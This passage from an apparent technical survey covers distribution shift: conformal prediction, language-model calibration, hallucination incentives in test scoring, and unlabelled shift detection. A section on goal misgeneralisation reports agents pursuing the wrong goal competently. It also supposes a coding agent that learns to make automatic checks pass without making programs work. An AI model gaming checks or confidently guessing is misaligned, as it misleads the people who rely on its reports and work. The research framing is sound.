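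### Correcting the guarantee for a known or gradual shift

If the shift is a covariate shift of known size, weights can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each labelled case by how much more common its input is in deployment than it was before:

w(x) = p\*(x) / p0(x)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled cases come from group A and 100 from group B, and the sets cover 95% of group A and 45% of group B. Overall coverage is 90%, but it falls to 60% if only 30% of the cases in deployment come from group A. The correction gives each case from group A a weight of 1/3 and each from group B a weight of 7. It then raises the threshold until the cases that score at or below it hold about 90% of the total weight. For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same procedure with ratios of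 class frequencies as the weights.

Weighting makes the labelled data less informative, because a few cases now count for much more than the rest. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

In this example, the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only 200. Coverage therefore varies more from one set of labelled cases to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

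The bigger difficulty is knowing the weights. A developer can estimate them from unlabelled inputs, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. If some deployment inputs never occurred among the labelled cases, no finite weight can make up for their absence. Weighting by inputs also assumes that the relation p(y|x) has stayed the same, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

For a shift that unfolds over time, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets after every prediction. Let α be the target error rate, such as 10%, and α_t the rate the method aims for at step t. The update is

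α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore balances nine hits, which matches the intended miss rate of 10%.

This guarantee holds however the data change. Because α_t can never go far below 0 or above 1, the effects of misses and hits on it have to balance in the long run. With these values and a starting α_t of 0.1, the error rate over 1,000 predictions must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%.

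A method could meet its long-run coverage target even if it missed many answers in a row after a sudden change, by making up for them later with sets too large to be useful. The original bound on short-term coverage held only if the size of the shift was known, the data followed a particular kind of process and the prediction model stayed fixed. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) removed these requirements with a version that adapts to the size of the shift.

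Adapting quickly is still difficult. In simulations with a sudden shift, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) compared existing methods with a new one that also revises its earlier predictions. The answers were numbers, so the prediction sets were intervals. In one setting, the existing methods' intervals contained the true answer 91% to 96% of the time overall, above the 90% target, but were at least a third wider than the new method's, and in one case more than twice as wide. The methods used different prediction models, which may account for part of the difference.

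All these adaptive methods need the correct answer soon after each prediction. That is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, but not for a diagnosis that doctors confirm months later or never.

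## Do language models know when they are on unfamiliar ground?

A language model does not have a single, well-defined training distribution. Its developer first trains it to predict text from a large part of the public web (pre-training), then fine-tunes it on a much smaller collection of instructions, conversations and tasks. Developers rarely publish either dataset, so users usually can't check whether a question resembles the training data.

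Some shifts are predictable. The training text stops at a certain date, called the knowledge cut-off. Nearly all of GPT-4's pre-training data dated from before September 2021, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A question about who leads a country reads the same before and after an election, so nothing in the question shows that the correct answer has changed. This is concept shift, and the model's answer and confidence stay as they were. Rare languages, specialist fields and very long documents are closer to covariate shift, because the training data contain few similar inputs. Users may also request tasks quite unlike those used in fine-tuning.

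A model can still perform well on unfamiliar inputs. When OpenAI machine-translated a multiple-choice exam into other languages, GPT-4 did better in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili than GPT-3.5 had done in English. That test measured only accuracy. Whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does depends partly on how we measure confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

**Token probability** is the probability a language model gives to each possible next token as it writes. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% has a geometric mean of 71%, although the probability of the whole sequence is only 36%. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is true, partly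 because the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80% sure". The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives two examples of how much stated confidence can depend on the wording of a question. One model correctly answered "lignite" when asked for a brown, fibrous type of coal, but wrote that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it wrote that it did not know when asked directly, but wrote a detailed, made-up answer when asked whether it knew. The paper presents these as illustrations, so they do not show how common the problem is.

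**Agreement** requires asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. If 70 of 100 replies give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes much more computation than asking once, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model with an old training cut-off could name the previous president in all 100 replies.

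### The first measurements

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, even on difficult logic questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

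Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". The largest model chose that option too rarely, even though it allowed the model to reject all the other answers, which image classifiers usually can't do.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The researchers collected 30 answers from the model to each trivia question, and if 20 were correct, they trained it to predict a two-thirds chance of success. These predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions.

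The probabilities from the predictor trained only on trivia were much worse on other tasks. The researchers measured ranking by AUROC (another name for AUC) and overall quality by a version of the Brier score, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On arithmetic, the predictor ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a predictor whose training included arithmetic, so the ranking carried over better than the probabilities. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than always predicting 50%.

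Most of these errors were underconfident, which is safer than overconfident. But when the researchers trained the predictor on four tasks and tested it on a fifth, a set of mathematical word problems, calibration improved and the remaining error was overconfidence.

### What fine-tuning does to confidence

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the model's calibration on the same set of exam questions before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The pre-trained model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the match is much worse after post-training.

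Rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a model can work out only that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. The cross-entropy loss used in pre-training is lowest, on average, if the model gives A a probability of 70%. Now suppose later training gives the model one point for each right answer. If it still answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, it earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If it always answers A, it earns an average of 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A hasn't changed. The same happens if training rewards the answers people prefer and they consistently prefer A.

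*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the third. That version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. The study also found that pre-trained models could be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, not just over individual tokens.

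Some of the lost calibration can be recovered. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing an RLHF model's scores by 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses a pre-trained model's confidence as a guide, which doesn't require questions with known answers. This method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% with a small Gemma model as the guide.

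Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found that, at every size tested, the post-trained versions had lower ECE and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Post-training covers many different procedures, so the loss of calibration in GPT-4 is better treated as a common risk than as a rule. Calibration can also differ greatly between successive models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% at a similar probability.

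### Trained on mathematics, tested on other subjects

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and reward only correct answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested how this training affects stated confidence when the subject changes.

Two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They were then tested on new problems of the same kind and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which these models could answer only about one in 20).

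One version of each model learned only from whether its answers were correct. The other learned through the researchers' own method, CALIBER, in which the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this with whether it was. The table shows the second estimate for the larger model.

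| Test | Accuracy, trained on correctness only | ECE | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3% | 0.162 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 0.400 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57.4% | 0.418 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.1% | 0.942 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

If the model trained on correctness alone was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that its average stated confidence stayed above 99% on all four tests while its accuracy fell from 83% to 5%. Its stated confidence was also almost useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. The training had raised the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on GPQA from 0.248 to 0.400.

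CALIBER greatly reduced the error, and the improvement carried over to subjects not included in the calibration training. On SimpleQA, the model's confidence fell in response to the unfamiliar questions, but it still averaged around 45% (on the same assumption) for answers that were right 5% of the time.

Matching each estimate to the right target seems to matter most after a shift. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics fell slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, but both models' ECE rose on all three other tests. The in-domain mathematics figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which stage of training to report. They didn't use the other tests for that choice.

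A competing method asked the model for its confidence only before it answered. On mathematics the larger model's ECE was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance, so it was probably giving nearly every problem about the same confidence. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.756.

Both models are small by current standards. Larger ones were also severely overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions released in early 2025. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, with calibration errors above 80%. Those results are partly due to the exam's design, because its creators kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. A sample selected for a model's mistakes will make that model look overconfident, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary questions. The figures are also a poor guide to later models,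 which have scored much higher.

### Agreement across languages and subjects

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all three kinds of confidence on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Agreement among 100 replies was clearly the best. Without any shift, its ECE over all the models and tasks was 0.090, compared with 0.197 for token probability and 0.268 for stated confidence.

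A hundred replies to every question is too many for most uses, so the researchers developed BASC, a method that needs only two replies to each of several hundred practice questions and no answer key. A single pair shows only whether those two replies agree, but if the second reply matches the first for 70 of 100 questions that produce similar internal states in the model, 70% is a reasonable estimate of how often replies to such questions agree. BASC learns to make these estimates from the model's internal state and adjusts them using further pairs. After that, it needs only one reply to each new question.

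They then tested BASC on questions that differed from the practice questions. In one test, the new questions were in a different group of languages (the eight languages in all included English, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian). In the others, the new questions came from different collections of mathematics problems or factual questions.

| Confidence | ECE, new languages | ECE, other mathematics | ECE, other factual questions |
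|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability, adjusted using pairs | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 replies | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When practice and test questions came from different collections, BASC still did better than token probability and stated confidence, but its calibration worsened. With questions from the same collection, its ECE had been 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on factual questions. The calibration of adjusted token probabilities worsened more. Their ECE on mathematics rose from 0.045 to 0.140, which was worse than with no adjustment.

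Only the two methods that used practice questions were tested under a shift in this experiment. Token probability, stated confidence and agreement among 100 replies did not use them, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the models' own training data covered the test. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a correction transfers than of how a model behaves on material missing from its training.

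BASC also has a mathematical guarantee, but it covers agreement rather than correctness, and Zollo and colleagues note that it no longer applies after a shift. Agreement was a weaker guide to correctness on factual questions than on mathematics, possibly because mistakes in a calculation lead to many different wrong answers, while a model can repeat the same false fact every time.

They also tried taking confidence from a paired pre-trained model, the general approach that had worked for GPT-4o, but found it poorly calibrated for their reasoning models. Long reasoning may partly explain the difference. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a model is calibrated when it can, in effect, predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. A model that has to work out the answer step by step may be unable to make that prediction.

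### A correction built into the model

Temperature scaling is unreliable after a shift for language models as well as image classifiers. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fitting the temperature on similar exam questions reduced a Llama 3.1 model's expected calibration error from 0.178 to 0.022, but fitting it on a general collection of instructions raised it to 0.251. Fitting on general instructions also made Vicuna's calibration worse, though it helped the other two models.

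Their alternative, CALM, changes the model itself. An inner step trains the model to give the right answers, while an outer step adjusts the scaling of its scores to spread probability over more options. The outer step doesn't need the correct answers. It assumes the model is overconfident, and the inner step keeps it from spreading probability too widely.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature from general instructions | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
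|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM reduced the ECE of all four models on exam questions after training on general instructions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, an earlier method from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), left ECE at 0.17 or higher on every model. Mistral lost eight percentage points of accuracy with CALM, so Jin and colleagues' description of the method as preserving accuracy is hard to accept for that model. The Llama and Mistral results also varied noticeably when the researchers repeated the training.

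The gains were smaller on questions that required a written answer. Training on one collection of factual questions and testing on another gave an average calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original models, and OLMo 2 did not improve. CALM may work partly by making confidence estimates more cautious, as fitting temperatures with unrelated textures did for image classifiers.

### Do exams teach models to guess?

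Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain confident false statements, or "hallucinations", in two steps. The first concerns pre-training. Some facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's doesn't help anyone work out another person's. A model that has learned to imitate text will therefore sometimes produce a plausible but false date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that we should expect a model that predicts text well to make some false statements, even under ideal conditions.

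The second step explains why the problem survives later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 400, it scores 600. If it guesses, its expected score is 640. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour the one that guesses.

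Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main existing tests instead of adding new tests for hallucination. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero only if

p > k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. The United Nations University quotes an instruction that tells the model the penalty and asks it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. In the example above, guessing would score 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while admitting ignorance would still score 600. One of the co-authors said in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle remove hallucinations completely. This doesn't contradict the 2023 argument, because a model that says "I don't know" is no longer simply imitating text.

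The CALIBER experiments offer some support for this account. Training that rewarded only correct answers made the models' stated confidence less accurate, and adding a reward for accurate confidence improved it. But the models always had to answer, so the experiments did not test whether they would learn to decline.

Abbott rejects the explanation in a response on his blog, *Why language models hallucinate*, writing "I don't buy it." The new scoring works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The larger Cohere model trained on correctness alone stated about 99% confidence on SimpleQA. If it followed the 75% rule, it would still answer nearly every question and lose an average of 2.8 points on each. Telling a model about the penalty can't help if its confidence doesn't fall. Training with the penalty could help, but the model would have to learn caution that carries over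 to subjects not covered in training, and CALIBER achieved this only in part.

Asking a model to be cautious can fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. The model gave three wrong dates.

### Agents that keep their skills and lose the goal

A question-answering model gives worse answers on unfamiliar input. An agent, which takes a series of actions to reach a goal, may instead keep all its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this failure.

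One experiment trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

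The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. This separates goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, where the designer rewards the wrong thing. The cause is closer to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. Reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so the training data did not favour the goal the designers intended.

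Shah and colleagues (2022) collected further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though doing so lost it points. Another example involved the language model Gopher. Its prompt showed dialogues in which the model asked for the value of each unknown letter before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. When given an expression with no unknown letters, Gopher often asked a needless question.

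Competently pursuing the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an ordinary drop in accuracy. If the CoinRun agent had lost its ability to jump, it would have fallen into the first pit and done nothing more. An agent that keeps its skills can do much more, and the more skilled it is, the more effectively it pursues the wrong goal. Low confidence may not reveal the problem, because the agent practised running to the right past obstacles and can be as confident in each action as it was in training.

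Ordinary tests can miss this failure completely. On new levels with the coin in its usual place, an agent that goes right gets the same score as one that seeks the coin. Similarly, if a company trains a coding agent only on projects whose automatic checks cover everything that matters, the agent might learn either to make the checks pass or to make the program work. Tests on similar projects could not distinguish the two. The difference would appear only when a customer used the agent on a project with incomplete checks.

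Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when even a small share of the training levels had the coin somewhere else. This remedy is simple, but the designers must first realize that the coin's position might mislead the agent. In hindsight, that is easy to see in a game with one coin. An agent that works for hours with real files and websites will meet many more features that happened to occur together in training, and its designers would have to guess which of them will stop occurring together in use. The 2022 examples come mostly from small artificial environments, so they show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in agents that do this kind of longer work.

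## Can a harmful shift be detected without labels?

In deployment, correct answers usually arrive late or never, so operators often have only unlabelled data for judging whether a model has become less accurate. No method can determine this from unlabelled data alone in general, because two deployment distributions can contain the same inputs but different correct answers, and the model will make the same predictions in both.

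### Why every method needs an assumption

In the made-up clinic from earlier, the number of coughing patients rose from 240 to 450 per 1,000. Suppose the clinic's model predicts flu for everyone with a cough and no flu for everyone else. It was correct for 88% of the original patients. Its accuracy after the rise depends on what brought in the extra coughs. It is 82% if the cause was a new booking rule, 85% if it was a flu outbreak, and 67% if it was wildfire smoke.

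The operator could estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the new patients, which gives 82%. This estimate is correct if the booking rule caused the shift but 15 points too high if the smoke did, because averaging confidence assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the problem is general. Even an analyst who knows the training distribution and the new distribution of inputs perfectly can work out the accuracy of any given classifier only if this knowledge, plus some assumption about the shift, leaves a single possible p(y|x). If two versions remain possible, a classifier will be more accurate under the first if, on every input where they differ, it gives an answer that is more probable under the first than under the second. The unlabelled data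 cannot show which version is true.

A method that always estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift must therefore sometimes be wrong under label shift, and vice versa. But the proof covers every conceivable classifier, and trained networks may behave more regularly. Most practical methods rely on some such regularity.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, but anyone who uses it as a safety alarm assumes that harmful shifts change the inputs and that harmless ones mostly do not.

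The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for comparing a single number, such as a patient's age, between the training data and the new data. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the training patients and 55% of the new ones are under 50, the gap at that age is 0.15. The test detects a shift if a gap as large as the largest one would arise by chance less often than a set threshold, usually 5% of the time. An image contains thousands of numbers, so researchers usually reduce it to a few before testing.

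In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several ways of detecting shift without labels on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, removing examples of one class, and altering images to mislead a classifier. Most of these changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 new images.

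The best method overall used the probabilities from an ordinary classifier trained on the original data. It ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities and required stronger evidence from each test, because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm. The table shows how often it detected the shift.

| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts | All shifts |
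|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% | 19% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% | 79% |

A popular alternative, training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. Conveniently, developers can use the deployed classifier itself to detect shifts. However, it reduces each image to ten probabilities, so this method misses any shift that leaves the distribution of those probabilities unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that such shifts are very rare unless an adversary designs them.

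### Detection is not the same as harm

Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old images showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the new images showed the same objects from the opposite side. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this shift was also harmless.

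Large samples make such alarms more common. Suppose the average of one input moves by 0.05 standard deviations, and the operator has 10,000 cases from before and 10,000 from after. The standard error of the difference is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations, so

z = 0.05 / 0.014 ≈ 3.5

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 2,500 comparisons. The test correctly detects a change in the input, but a model that barely uses this input would make almost the same predictions as before.

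The opposite mistake, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and its error rate stays at 5% for most people but rises from 5% to 60%, worse than a coin toss, for a group that makes up 1% of cases. The overall error rate rises by only 0.01 × 55 = 0.55 percentage points. Even with correct labels for 10,000 cases before the shift and 10,000 after, this change would give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

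Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose a separate check for harm. They use the classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones to find the images most typical of the new data, and a person then labels those. If the original model misclassifies many of them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images, so the check greatly reduces the labelling needed but does not eliminate it.

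### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach tries to estimate accuracy directly. The method that Garg and colleagues propose, average thresholded confidence, assumes that one confidence threshold gives the right error count both before and after the shift. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases held out from training. Suppose it is right about 900 of 1,000.
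2. Find the confidence level that exactly 100 of those cases fall below, to match the 100 errors. Suppose it is 70%.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases fall below 70%. If 250 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. Only the numbers have to match.

On new photographs for ImageNet's categories, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The average difference was 2.7 points on satellite images and 3.9 on damaged CIFAR-10 images. Simply averaging the model's confidence was much worse, with differences of 6.0, 12.8 and 11.9 points, even after temperature scaling. (The thresholded estimates use a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are, instead of the top probability alone.)

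The method did much worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of member, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is then shown others. On four such datasets, the average difference ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. Averaging confidence did even worse, at 22 to 30 points. The reason is probably the same as for confident errors in general: a network can be as confident about the new breeds as it was about the old ones, so few cases fall below the threshold and the estimated accuracy stays high.

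Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple artificial setting, where one feature always indicates the right answer, another is spurious, and only the strength of the spurious correlation changes. But if the reliable feature's range of values also shrinks, the method overestimates accuracy. The proof gives limited reassurance in practice, because the later ODP-Bench comparison found that accuracy estimates failed on real datasets with strong spurious features.

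### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between models' accuracies before and after a shift. Fitting that line normally requires labels from the new distribution, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate it from how often models' predictions agree.

Agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer, can be measured without labels. Baek and colleagues found that when neural networks' accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line, the agreement of pairs of these networks does too, and the two lines nearly coincide. An operator can therefore measure the agreement of many pairs before and after the shift, fit a line, and use it to estimate each model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before. The estimate depends on the same pattern holding for the new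 data.

For ImageNetV2, with accuracy and agreement both on the stretched scale introduced earlier, the fitted lines are

new agreement = 0.972 × old agreement − 0.274

new accuracy = 0.946 × old accuracy − 0.309

For a network that was 80% accurate on the original images, the first line predicts about 71% and the second, which requires labels, gives about 69%.

The next table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The agreement figures come from a refined version of the method that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

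| Data after the shift | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| A remake of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Breast-tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues put the typical error at 2 points or less where accuracy follows a line, which is slightly low given the figure of 3.9 for CIFAR-10.2. On the datasets in the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. An operator could have seen the poor fit in agreement from unlabelled data and concluded that the estimates were unreliable, a check that the confidence threshold does not offer.

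The method needs at least three networks, though versions of a single network saved at different stages of training work almost as well. It does not work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement follows a different line from their accuracy. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide for neural networks.

The check also misses some shifts. If the right answers change but the inputs do not, every pair of networks agrees as often as before, so the points lie exactly on a line and the estimated accuracy is the same as before the shift. The estimate can therefore pass the check and still be wrong by any amount.

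### Asking an outside model

The estimates described so far depend on the tested model or on others trained on the same data, which may share its mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a model such as CLIP, which was trained on much broader data and which they assume will handle the shift better. Their FRAP method adjusts CLIP's confidence to match the tested model's, then blends the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident about an image. It counts the tested model as wrong when its prediction differs from the blend by more than a threshold set on labelled data from before the shift.

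Across 18 sets of shifted images, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. FRAP was the most accurate method on only six of the 18 sets. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.4 points, while a simple method based on the change in average confidence was off by 2.0.

FRAP's advantage also comes only partly from CLIP's knowledge. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below the 8.5 for the confidence threshold. An outside model cannot remove the basic limit, because when the right answers change, CLIP's training data may be as out of date as the tested model's.

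The same experiments show that an operator who relies on published error figures could greatly overestimate how precise an estimate is. On new versions of CIFAR-10, the confidence threshold's estimates were off by about 13 points, compared with 3 in the original study. The gap may be due to the 2026 experiments including networks saved at various stages of training, since Baek and colleagues had already found that the threshold works poorly for inaccurate networks.

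### Flagging single unfamiliar inputs

Two-sample tests and accuracy estimates describe a whole batch of cases. A doctor with one patient needs to know about that patient, so many researchers have built detectors that score inputs one at a time. These detectors assume that an unfamiliar input will produce a measurable sign, such as low confidence, unusual internal features or a low probability under a model of the training data. They can't detect a shift that only changes how often each kind of case occurs, because each new case may look ordinary.

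Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested detectors on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and from hospitals across the United States. They left some groups, including emergency admissions and patients with epilepsy or kidney failure, out of the training data. They then trained models to predict death in hospital and checked whether the models were less certain about the excluded groups. None of the methods, which included ensembles and dropout sampling, could reliably pick out the excluded patients, except for newborns, who differed from the other patients on more inputs than any other group.

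They also multiplied one randomly chosen input by up to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most models became more certain as the value became more extreme, as Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks would predict, so using uncertainty to find the corrupted records was worse than guessing. Two simple models of the input data did much better, but they too missed most of the unfamiliar patient groups. These results are about detecting unfamiliar data, which need not be harmful, since a model may predict well for a group it has never seen.

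A generative model learns a probability density over inputs, but it can give a high density to inputs unlike its training data. Density alone is therefore an unreliable way to recognise foreign inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this when they trained a model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers.

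They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical image of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

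Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the images vary. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an image consisted of 3,072 independent values drawn from a normal distribution. The image with the highest density would be a uniform grey, with every value at the average, but nearly all random draws would be speckled. A plain image can therefore have a very high density and still be quite unlike the training data.

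### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring rules will not solve the problem, because detectors based on confidence or internal features measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Feature-based detectors measure whether the classifier's internal features for that input are far from those seen in training. Both results often match whether the input came from a different distribution, but not always.

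In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A standard detector based on the distance between features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network placed dogs and cats in nearly the same region, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. Detectors that use confidence can also raise false alarms, because networks are less confident about ambiguous images of known classes too.

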